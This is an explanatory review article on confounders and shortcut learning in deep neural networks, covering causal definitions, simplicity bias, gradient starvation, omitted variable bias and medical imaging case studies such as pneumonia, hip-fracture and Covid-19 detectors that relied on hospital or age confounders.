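# Confounders in deep learning: how they drive predictions, and whether to correct the data or the model

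## What is a confounder, and when is a predictor spurious?

In deep learning, "confounder" usually means a variable that is related to both a network's input and the outcome it predicts, and that the researcher does not want the prediction to depend on. Age in a study of brain disease is the usual example. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, trained a network to distinguish 122 people with HIV from 223 healthy controls using MRI scans of their brains. The patients were 51 years old on average and the controls 45. Brains change with age, so a network could beat chance just by estimating age and labeling the older-looking brains as HIV, without having learned anything about the effects of the virus.

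The network partly relied on age to recognise HIV. Zhao and colleagues trained a small second network to predict age from the numbers that the first network computed from the controls' scans, and its predictions correlated with true age at 0.95. They also looked at a subset in which patients and controls had the same ages. The first network recognised 66% of the older HIV patients in that subset but only 36% of the younger ones. Age is easy to predict from scans. In *Brain-PACE* (2026), a network estimated it with a mean error of between 2.2 and 3.1 years in four different groups of people.

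### Inputs, outcomes and features

The input (X) is the data given to the network, here a scan. The outcome (Y) is what the network has to predict, here the diagnosis, and Z is the confounder. Researchers fit the network on a training set of examples with known outcomes, then measure its performance on a test set of held-out examples. They usually make both sets by splitting one collection at random, so an age gap between patients and controls appears in both. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) warn in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that developers assume test-set performance will carry over to the clinic, but it often does not.

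An image network has a backbone of many layers, which turns the image into a list of numbers called learned features, and a last layer, which combines these features into a prediction. Training adjusts the backbone until the features help to predict the outcome. When patients are older than controls, a feature that tracks age helps to predict who is a patient.

A common score for such models is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the HIV study, ranking the participants by age, without using any scans, would give an AUC of about 0.62, assuming ages in each group follow a bell curve. Researchers call a decision rule a shortcut if it works on the usual test data but fails when conditions change.

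### The practitioner's definition and the causal one

In *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022) define confounding effects as those that act on both the brain images and the prediction target "but are considered irrelevant". They add that whether a variable counts as a confounder depends on the research question, not the data. The possible confounders they list include scanners, processing software, head motion, age, sex and genetics.

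Epidemiologists define a confounder more strictly. They study how an exposure, such as a treatment or a habit, affects an outcome, and a confounder is a common cause of both. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) describes how such a variable can produce an association between treatment and outcome that is not causal.

Replacing "causes both" with "correlates with both" makes the definition of a confounder inadequate, as VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain in *On the definition of a confounder*. Anyone can check correlations from the data, and the traditional definition in statistics came close to relying on them alone. However, some variables precede the exposure and correlate with both exposure and outcome, yet adjusting for them adds bias. This can happen when the variable is the joint result of two hidden causes,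 one tied to the exposure and the other to the outcome.

VanderWeele and Shpitser tested six candidate definitions of a confounder against two requirements. Adjusting for all confounders should remove all confounding, and adjusting for each one should help to reduce or remove bias in at least some analysis. Only one candidate met both, and it builds on a definition of no confounding. There is no confounding given a set of variables S if, among people with the same values of S, the actual exposure A is independent of Y<sub>a</sub>, the outcome a person would have if the exposure were set to a. Such a set is minimal if no smaller subset of it also meets this condition. A confounder is a pre-exposure variable that belongs to at least one minimal set.

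*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) shows why a variable associated with both exposure and outcome is not necessarily a confounder. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the effect of smoking in pregnancy on infant deaths. Birthweight is strongly associated with both, so a search for correlates would select it. But smoking affects birthweight, so birthweight is a step on the path from smoking to death, not a common cause of the two. Adjusting for it produces the well-known finding that, among babies of low birthweight, those whose mothers smoked die less often.

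The practitioner's definition of a confounder is wider than the causal one, since it includes a hospital's scanner, which does not cause disease. It also doesn't require an exposure. A scan is not a treatment, and often the outcome causes the input. In Castro and colleagues' example of skin cancer confirmed by biopsy, the cancer causes the lesion's appearance in the photograph, and editing the photograph would not change the biopsy result. It therefore makes little sense to ask which common cause distorts the "effect" of the photograph on the cancer. Dockès and colleagues quote a textbook as saying that, for purely predictive goals, "the concept of confounding does not even apply". This is correct for the causal concept, but practitioners borrowed the word to describe a different kind of problem, such as the HIV network's difficulty recognising HIV in a thirty-year-old.

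### Four situations

The simplest case is a common cause, with arrows from Z to both the input and the outcome. *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine* explains that Alzheimer's disease generally appears late in life and shrinks the brain, but that normal ageing shrinks it too. A shrunken brain on a scan therefore has two possible explanations. In a simpler example from Castro and colleagues, sunlight damages skin cells and also raises vitamin D. Vitamin D levels therefore predict skin damage, but if this account is right, taking vitamin D pills would not affect the skin. Among people with equal sun exposure, vitamin D levels would no longer predict skin damage.

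Sometimes the link exists only because of who entered the study. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes a collection of chest X-rays in which the "normal" and "viral pneumonia" images all came from children, while the Covid-19 images came mainly from older adults. Maps of the regions the classifier relied on highlighted the shoulder, where a child's growing bones differ from an adult's. The project's medical experts were the ones who questioned this. Selection can also link two unrelated things. Chyzhyk and colleagues imagine a hospital that admits people because they have disease A or disease B. Among its patients, someone without A is likely to have B, so each disease appears to protect against the other. Admission here is a collider, a variable with two causes. Adjusting for a collider creates the same false link as selecting on it.

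A third possibility is a mark in the image itself. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) recounts a study by Zech and colleagues (2018), who trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The networks had learned to detect a metal token that technicians lay on the patient and that shows in a corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals place it slightly differently, so its position helped predict how common the disease was. Skin photographs pose a similar problem, because doctors often mark suspicious lesions. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues, 2026) separates such marks from variables like age and sex, because the image fully determines whether a mark is present, whereas a brain scan only partly reveals a person's age or sex.

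Finally, Z may act on the outcome through the input. Age changes the brain, and those changes may raise the risk of disease. The scan then contains real biological information about the disease, even though that information can be predicted from age. Pfeuffer and colleagues use the word confounder only for a variable that has both a mediated effect of this kind and a direct effect on the outcome.

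Age in a study of Alzheimer's disease can fit several of these descriptions at once. It alters the scan, it may raise the risk of disease through changes both visible and not visible on the scan, and it may differ between patients and controls only because of whom the clinic recruited. Castro and colleagues stress that statistics alone cannot distinguish a common cause, an intermediate step and a collider, and that deciding what to adjust for requires knowing how the data arose.

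### Spurious relative to a purpose

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. A spurious predictor is a feature that predicts the outcome in the data at hand only because both are tied to a confounder or to how the data were collected. Such a predictor may still be useful. In Bell and Wang's example, the phase of the moon governs both the tides and the brightness of moonlight. Neither affects the other, yet someone could forecast changes in the tide fairly well from how bright the night is.

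Machine-learning researchers seldom apply the causal test. Bell and Wang examined 287 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts and found 12 that used a causal criterion. In total, 126 papers objected that the correlation fails on new data, 104 that it is irrelevant to the task, 80 that it does harm, and 53 that a human would not use it; some papers made more than one objection. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness mostly reflects what the developer or user intends. This is right for age but goes rather far for the children's shoulders, since no clinic serves a population in which every Covid-19 patient is an adult and every healthy person is a child.

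If a health service wants to forecast which of its own members will develop dementia, a network can validly use age inferred from a brain scan, because older members are more likely to develop the disease. Chyzhyk and colleagues make the same argument about head motion. In many diseases, patients move more in the scanner than healthy people do, and this will remain true wherever doctors use the tool, so forcing it to ignore motion is counterproductive. But a date of birth costs far less than an MRI scan, so the scan must add information beyond age to justify its price.

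*Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* (Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda, 2017) defines a confound as a variable that affects the images and whose association with the outcome in the sample is not representative of the population where the model will be used. By this definition, age is not a confound if the sample is representative, however strongly it affects the scans. The same sample becomes biased, and age becomes a confound, if the model is used in a population where age and disease are related differently.

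Castro and colleagues describe a hypothetical prostate cancer tool trained mostly on younger men, with images from a high-resolution research scanner, then used in clinics with older patients and weaker scanners. The model may have learned to treat image quality as a sign of risk, and the training data alone may not be enough to correct this. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* reports that Neto and colleagues found that models adjusted only on the development data were not robust once selection bias had changed the target data, and concluded that the adjustment also needs data from the target population.

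Testing a scientific hypothesis is more demanding still, because even a stable and accurate predictor can mislead. Pfeuffer and colleagues consider researchers who predict alcohol misuse from brain scans to learn how the disorder shows in the brain. Sex correlates with misuse for social reasons, and a network can infer sex from a scan. The network will then assign a higher probability of misuse to any male-looking brain, including one with no change related to the disorder. That may improve the prediction, but it isn't evidence about the disorder. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias, because the model attributes the effect of a left-out variable to the scan.

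Researchers have long mixed up prediction and explanation. Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, found that many disciplines assume a model with high explanatory power will also predict well. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) treats prediction, explanation and causal inference as mathematically distinct problems, where success at one does not establish success at another. Hernán and colleagues point out that a data set with known outcomes is enough to measure how well a model predicts, but no metric computed from observational data can show that a causal estimate is accurate. For example, an earlier hospital stay may predict death among patients with heart failure, but this does not mean that keeping them out of hospital would save them.

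### Correcting the data or the model

Researchers who decide that a variable is a nuisance can correct either the data or the model. To correct the data before training, they can regress the confounder out by predicting each image feature from Z, usually with a linear model, and keeping only the remainder. They can also balance the sample by selecting, matching or weighting participants until Z and the outcome are unrelated in it. To correct the model, they can use decorrelation methods, which remove information about Z, or at least the linear information, from the learned features or the predictions, either through a penalty during training or through an operation on the features afterwards. They can also enter Z as a control variable with its own term beside the input's, so that the model estimates the two effects together.

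## Why do neural networks learn confounders, and why does ordinary testing miss it?

Training only measures how far a network's predictions are from the recorded outcomes, not which features the network uses to make them. In the HIV study, signs of age could therefore be as useful for prediction as signs of the virus.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls reliance on such unintended features shortcut learning, and argues that many seemingly unrelated failures are cases of it. For example, one network recognised cows on grassland but not on a beach, and the language model BERT picked the right argument more often than chance by detecting the word "not".

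### Four levels of decision rule

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four levels by the data each rule works on. Their example is a network that has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons.

| Level | Training data | New data of the same kind | Data of a different kind | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless rule | Fails | Fails | Fails | Answer "star" if any pixel is white |
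| Overfitting | Works | Fails | Fails | Memorise each training picture |
| Shortcut | Works | Works | Fails | Go by the object's location |
| Intended rule | Works | Works | Works | Go by the object's shape |

In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily learned to classify new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have separated the original pictures, because the moons were smaller than the stars.

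Nothing in these training pictures indicates that the network should classify by shape. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", although people usually have clear expectations about it. The network's design also affects which rule it learns. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have learned the location shortcut.

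Animals also take shortcuts. In an experiment at Oxford, rats navigated a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. They had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which surprised the researchers because rats have poor colour vision. When the researchers controlled for smell, the ability disappeared. Geirhos and colleagues report this story from a personal communication, so it is an anecdote and not a published result. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the argument, adds a case in which researchers trained pigeons to recognise breast cancer in images. One pigeon was right 85% of the time and four pigeons together 99%, but few people would conclude from this that pigeons understand cancer.

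Comparative psychologists have a rule, proposed by Lloyd Morgan more than a century ago, against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one would explain it. Geirhos and colleagues recommend applying the same rule to neural networks, so that a good score is not taken as evidence of a more advanced ability if a shortcut would explain it.

### Why ordinary test data cannot expose a shortcut

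Statisticians call randomly split training and test sets i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every example is a separate draw from the same source. A random split is a good check for overfitting, because a network cannot have memorised examples it has never seen. However, it also gives the test set the same relationships as the training set, such as the age gap in the HIV study. If stars are always at the top right or bottom left in the training set, they will be in the test set too.

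The location rule and the shape rule give the same answer for every picture in such data, so their test scores are identical, and a larger test set would not separate them. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that telling them apart requires out-of-distribution data, meaning data that differ systematically from the training data. For example, varying the size of the objects at random would make a rule that counts white pixels fail.

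This argument is strictly correct only if the shortcut and the intended rule always agree. In most real collections they sometimes disagree, so the test set contains some evidence of the problem, but the average score doesn't show it. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trained a network to distinguish blond from dark hair in 162,000 photographs of celebrities, of which only 0.85% showed blond men. The network was right 94.61% of the time on average, but only 40.35% of the time for blond men. Ordinary test data can reveal this gap, much as the age-matched subset revealed the problem in the HIV study, but only if someone suspects the confounder and it has been recorded.

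### Simplicity bias

Some successful rules are easier to learn than others, so whether a network learns the intended one is not just a matter of luck. Geirhos and colleagues list four things that affect how easy a rule is to learn: the network's architecture, the training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network). Standard training tends to find simple rules, which is known as simplicity bias.

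In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary between two classes needs to classify as well as that feature allows. A feature is very simple if a single threshold separates the classes, and more complex if the classes alternate in several bands.

In one experiment, researchers trained networks to distinguish two classes of images. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to classify the images well, and a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. Four well-known types of network, each trained on 50,000 joined images, reached 100%.

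Shah and colleagues then replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen one. Replacing the digits made the networks' outputs unrelated to the correct class. The outputs hardly changed when they replaced the photographs, so the networks had learned nothing usable from the cars and trucks.

Networks can rely on a simple feature even when it is a worse predictor than complex ones, so the digits' slight advantage as a predictor does not explain this result. Shah and colleagues made artificial data with one simple feature that could predict the class 95% of the time and many complex features that could each predict it 100% of the time. Networks trained on these data were right on only 94.0% to 94.9% of test examples, and accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers scrambled the simple feature. The same kinds of network reached 100% when the simple feature was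 left out of the data. The networks trained with the simple feature fitted at least 98.4% of their training examples, so they must have memorised many of the exceptions to the simple rule instead of learning a complex one.

Trying many optimiser settings did not help, nor did averaging several networks. Shah and colleagues also suggest that spurious features in real data are usually simple. This is plausible for a metal token on an X-ray, which is surely easier to detect than pneumonia. It is less obvious that age is easier to detect in a brain scan than HIV.

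### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias doesn't explain why a network that has learned an easy feature fails to learn the others later. Part of the reason is cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classification. Training adjusts the network in small steps, and the gradient of the loss determines the direction and size of each step. With two classes, an example's contribution to the gradient at the network's output is proportional to one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so it is fifty times smaller at a probability of 0.99 than at 0.5. Once an easy feature lets the network classify an example correctly with high confidence, that example contributes almost nothing to learning any other feature.

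*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation and tested it on photographs of cats and dogs. The researchers made every dog picture brighter and every cat picture darker, then trained a standard network on them. It reached 100% accuracy on test pictures altered the same way, but only 43.2% on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. The training pictures still showed whiskers, ears and everything else that distinguishes cats from dogs, but the network had relied on brightness alone.

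The same paper proves a limit on how well a simplified network learns a rare feature. Suppose every example of a class has one feature, only a tenth of them also have a second, and neither feature appears in the other class. If training stops when the network is 99.99% confident about examples with only the common feature, its confidence about an example with only the rare feature is at most 72%, even though that feature identifies the class perfectly.

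Pezeshki and colleagues later gave a more general account, in which one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens under cross-entropy loss when two features differ in strength and how the network learns one depends on how it learns the other. The proof covers two features and an idealised, very wide network, but they found similar behaviour in ordinary networks.

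They illustrate the effect with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can predict every move in the book by following the arrows, and once it does, training no longer pushes it to learn chess. They think the problem is that the network doesn't also learn the game, not that it learns the arrows. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to blocking, in which an animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fails to learn that a second, equally reliable signal does too.

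### What later work has confirmed and revised

Later studies support the claim that networks favour easy features, but they disagree about the cause. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises work by Hermann and colleagues, who found that networks use easily available features even when others predict better. Deeper networks did this more, and linear models did not. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, did find a preference for shortcuts in linear networks when most training examples share the shortcut feature. Some researchers had attributed shortcuts to the tendency of training to place the class boundary as far as possible from the examples. Lim and colleagues found that the preference remained after they controlled for this distance, so this tendency cannot be the only major cause.

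The strength of a feature also matters. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a simple linear model with one reliable feature and one spurious one. Let β<sub>c</sub> and β<sub>s</sub> be the strengths of the reliable and spurious features in the input, and α the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the correct class. The model relies on the spurious feature when β<sub>s</sub>(2α − 1) is greater than β<sub>c</sub>. If the spurious feature agrees with the class 95% of the time, the model relies on it once it is more than about 1.1 times as strong as the reliable feature, even though the reliable feature is always right.

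Recent work suggests that whether a network learns the easiest possible solution depends on the optimiser and the amount of data. If so, Geirhos and colleagues went too far when they wrote that networks always learn it. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, the classic optimiser, with a newer one called Muon, which learns features at a more even rate. The researchers added a spurious pixel to images of handwritten digits. Stochastic gradient descent's bias towards the dominant feature helped when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then dominant. When the pixel was bright, the same bias led the network to rely on the shortcut, and Muon did better.

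Geirhos and colleagues argued that larger data sets still contain many shortcut opportunities. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) examines when a network uses them, treating learning as compression. Each rule requires a fixed number of bits to describe, plus extra bits for every example it predicts imperfectly. The network should learn the rule with the lowest total. For example, if the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per example, its total becomes lower after 10,000 examples.

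More data therefore removes a simple shortcut if the intended rule predicts better, but it can also introduce a complicated one. Marty and colleagues tested both cases with networks that classified handwritten digits as small or large. Every image had three features: the shape of the digit, a colour and a watermark. The colour was easy to use but unreliable. Each of several environments had a different set of watermark patterns, so learning to use the watermark took many examples. The researchers varied how well each feature predicted the answer. With more data, networks switched from colour to shape when the shape was the best predictor, and from shape to watermark when the watermark was. The data size at which they switched was close to what the theory predicted, with a correlation of 0.976 across set-ups.

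A collection of scans from many hospitals could plausibly behave like the watermark case, because each scanner leaves its own subtle traces. But the experiments used artificial images with a few separate features, and Marty and colleagues say that real tasks are messier. The theory also seems to conflict with one of Shah and colleagues' results. Their networks had enough data to learn the complex features perfectly when the simple feature was absent, but did not switch to them when the simple feature was present.

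*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that no single layer is responsible for a shortcut. Early layers contribute mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and late layers by losing the intended one. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks on the earlier task of joined digits and photographs in repeated rounds, using a method that pushes them towards features they have not yet used. The middle layers of networks from later rounds held substantially more information about the photographs, which suggests that extreme simplicity bias is not inevitable, at least in simple settings. In language models, however, several related methods for making networks learn different features did no better than ordinary ensembles.

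### Omitted variable bias

Even a learner with no preference for simple features would often use a confounder, because that reduces its error. One example is a common benchmark in which a network must say whether a coloured digit is below five. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape can predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one part of the training data and 80% in the other. Pezeshki and colleagues found that a standard network reached 91.1% accuracy in training but 23.7% on test images in which colour matched the label only 10% of the time. A network trained on grey images scored 73.0% on the test. Starvation may have contributed to the standard network's reliance on colour, but colour also predicted the training labels better than shape did.

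Pfeuffer and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. They assume that the input and the confounder make separate contributions to the outcome, which add up:

E[Y | X, Z] = β<sub>0</sub> + f<sub>X</sub>(X) + f<sub>Z</sub>(Z)

- E[Y | X, Z] is the expected outcome, meaning the average of Y among cases with the same input X and the same confounder Z.
- β<sub>0</sub> is a constant, equal to the average outcome overall.
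- f<sub>X</sub>(X) is the direct effect of the input: what it contributes to the expected outcome when the confounder is held fixed.
- f<sub>Z</sub>(Z) is the direct effect of the confounder when the input is held fixed.

Both effects average zero over the population, since the constant already contains the overall average. Now suppose that a network receives only X, and that training minimises its squared error. Apart from the constant, the function with the smallest possible error is:

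g(X) = f<sub>X</sub>(X) + E[f<sub>Z</sub>(Z) | X]

The last term, the omitted variable bias, is the average direct effect of the confounder among cases with the same input. With a brain scan, the network estimates age from the scan and adds the effect of that age on the outcome. The prediction includes the confounder's whole direct effect if the input reveals the confounder completely, as when it is a visible mark, but only the part predictable from the input if the input reveals it partly.

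The proof starts from the fact that the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average outcome given the available information, which here is E[Y | X]. We find it by taking the expected outcome given both X and Z, then averaging over the values of Z that occur with that X. This averaging leaves f<sub>X</sub>(X) unchanged, because X is fixed, and replaces f<sub>Z</sub>(Z) with its average given X.

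The theorem describes the best function for the whole population, which a flexible network would approach with unlimited data. More data of the same kind reduces random error but brings the network closer to g(X) rather than f<sub>X</sub>(X). Pfeuffer and colleagues confirmed this with simulated images for which they knew the true effects. Without control variables, the networks' estimates remained biased as the training set grew, and the bias was larger when the confounder's effect was stronger. They found the same pattern for yes-or-no outcomes, which the theorem does not cover.

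The bias is zero exactly when E[f<sub>Z</sub>(Z) | X] is zero for every input that can occur. This happens if the confounder Z has no direct effect on the outcome, or if Z is independent of the input X. It can also happen when X and Z are dependent, if X affects the spread of the confounder's effect but not its average. A lack of linear correlation between X and Z does not guarantee zero bias, because a network can also use a nonlinear relationship between them.

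Under the theorem, only the direct effect of a confounder such as age is misattributed and counts as bias. Any effect age has through changes visible on the scan is part of f<sub>X</sub>(X).

### A worked example

Let the confounder Z and another variable U be independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The input is X = Z + U, so Z accounts for half of the variance of X. The outcome is Y = X + Z + noise, where the noise has mean 0 and is unrelated to the other variables. The direct effect of the input is f<sub>X</sub>(X) = X, a line with slope 1, and the direct effect of the confounder is f<sub>Z</sub>(Z) = Z.

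A model that receives only X has to estimate Z from X. Because Z and U contribute equally to X, the best estimate is E[Z | X] = X/2. The theorem then gives g(X) = X + X/2 = 1.5X, so the model learns a slope of 1.5, although the direct effect is 1. A linear regression that also received Z would recover the slope of 1.

More data makes the estimated slope more precise, but the estimates still centre on the wrong value, 1.5. If the noise also has variance 1, the standard error is about 0.09 with 100 examples and about 0.009 with 10,000.

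An ordinary test set does not reveal the problem. Without the noise, which affects both models equally, the outcome is X + Z. A model with slope 1.5 has an error of X + Z − 1.5X = (Z − U)/2, with an average square of 0.5. A model with the correct slope of 1 has an error of Z, with an average square of 1. The correct model's average squared error is twice as large because the model does not use X's correlation with Z.

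Suppose both models are used in a new setting where Z no longer has a direct effect, so that Y = X + noise. Apart from the noise, the model with slope 1.5 is off by half of X, an average squared error of 0.5, and the model with slope 1 makes no error. If the direct effect of Z has reversed, as colour's did in the test images of digits, the gap between their errors is larger.

| Where the models are tested | Squared error with slope 1.5 | Squared error with slope 1 |
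|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test data: Y = X + Z + noise | 0.5 | 1 |
| Z has lost its direct effect: Y = X + noise | 0.5 | 0 |
| Z's direct effect has reversed: Y = X − Z + noise | 2.5 | 1 |

The model with slope 1.5 has the same error of 0.5 in the first two settings, so even a researcher who tested it in both would see no drop in performance. They would notice the problem only by comparing it with the model that has the correct slope, but they would already have discarded the correct model if they had chosen between the two on ordinary test data.

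## Which published models turned out to rely on a confounder?

### Pneumonia and the hospital

The metal token on chest X-rays was one sign of a larger confounder, the hospital. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied pneumonia detectors using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker, since most of its X-rays came from portable machines, often because an inpatient was too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Its labels also counted cases where the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as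 a possibility.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia using X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 on test images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana, 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone. The combined score was higher because the network could tell the hospitals apart. In roughly three quarters of the pairs that the AUC compares in the combined test set, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without it came from NIH, so recognising the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861, a comparison added only after an external review of the analysis.

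Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of test images from Mount Sinai and NIH. It did not need the metal token to do this. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough for the network to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every sample, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

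| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals differed, the better the networks did on ordinary test data and the worse they did in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. Pooling the hospitals' data inflated the test score, but the network trained on the full data from both still did better in Indiana than networks trained on Mount Sinai (0.756) or NIH (0.725) alone.

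Data from a single hospital can have the same problem. A network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's wards, where the pneumonia rate was 41.1%, or its emergency department, where it was 32.8%. The two units used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

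### Hip fractures and hospital routine

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, collected 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture, from 9,024 patients. They had unusually detailed records of how each X-ray came about, with five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner, the technician and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority.

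Their network detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Networks of the same kind also predicted each of the 19 other variables better than chance, including the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00. Most of these variables were associated with fracture, as expected, since doctors handle patients differently when they suspect a fracture. The hospital variables known when the X-ray was taken predicted fractures better than the image did, with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the predictions.

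To find out what the network relied on, the researchers built new test sets with equal numbers of patients with and without fractures. They used the same fracture images in each set but chose comparison patients who were increasingly similar to the fracture patients. The AUC was 0.77 with randomly chosen comparison patients and 0.76 with patients matched on age and sex. It fell to 0.67 when they matched all five patient variables, and to 0.52 when they also matched the hospital variables. An AUC of 0.52 is indistinguishable from guessing, so the network had apparently learned almost nothing about fractures.

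This may be partly because the network was poorly suited to finding fractures. Its backbone had been trained on everyday photographs, and the network received images of only 299 by 299 pixels. Zech and colleagues suspected that shrinking X-rays removes fine signs of disease and makes networks rely more on confounders.

Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on Gale and colleagues' hip-fracture network, which had the best published results. Its AUC was 0.99 whether the comparison patients were chosen at random or matched. Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match on in this dataset, so an unrecorded confounder could still have contributed to the AUC, but the result shows that a network can do well on a matched test.

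### Covid-19 and the source of the image

In 2020, many research groups published networks that detected Covid-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that these groups often took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. In such data, any consistent difference between the sources predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

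DeGrave said in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that researchers usually share instructions for building their models rather than the trained models. DeGrave's team therefore built its own networks in the same way. Its results apply to the published method, but not directly to any published network.

The first training collection combined 408 Covid-19 X-rays, taken from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH. Networks trained on it had an average AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources, but only 0.76 on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. The researchers expected fewer shortcuts in the Spanish collection because its positive and negative images came from one region. But networks trained on it generalized no better, with an AUC of 0.995 on held-out Spanish images and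 0.70 on the first collection.

Some people with Covid-19 have no visible signs of it on an X-ray, which could have explained the drop without a confounder. But the drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. Using simpler networks did not reduce it either.

The researchers then edited images to find out what the networks were using. In one example, they took a positive and a negative X-ray and swapped the small markers that show the left or right side of the body. The network's estimated probability of Covid-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about one half. Only about four in 1,000 random patches of the same size raised the estimate more. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the estimate.

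Age can also separate the sources, as in the collection whose healthy X-rays all came from children. In *The effect of dataset confounding on predictions of deep neural networks*, Garcia Santa Cruz, Husch and Hertel combined X-rays of children from Guangzhou with X-rays of American adults to measure this effect. They trained one set of networks on pneumonia cases that were all adults and healthy cases that were all children. These networks scored well on test data with the same pattern, but on a balanced test set they detected pneumonia in only 0.6% of the sick children and classified every healthy adult as sick.

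Adding a few exceptions to the training data helped with children but not with adults. When 5% of the training images broke the pattern, the networks recognised 59% of sick children if sick children were the rare group, and 86% of healthy children if healthy children were. For adults, both figures were below 2%. This may be because pneumonia was harder to detect in the adults. Networks trained on balanced data had an AUC of 0.77 for adults and 0.99 for children.

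### Knee X-rays and diet

Another way to expose confounders is to have a network predict something the image should not reveal. In a 2024 study, Hill, Koback and Schilling used knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research project, to predict whether people avoided beer or refried beans. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports surprisingly accurate predictions, while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) calls the accuracy for refried beans moderate.

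The researchers traced the predictions about diet to confounders such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinic. These could plausibly predict diet because the project recruited at several sites, and people in different places eat differently. A network could also predict the year an X-ray was taken. The researchers tried to remove these confounders with only marginal success, because when they blocked one, the network used another. If they had instead predicted something medically plausible, such as future knee pain, a result based on the same confounders might have been mistaken for a discovery.

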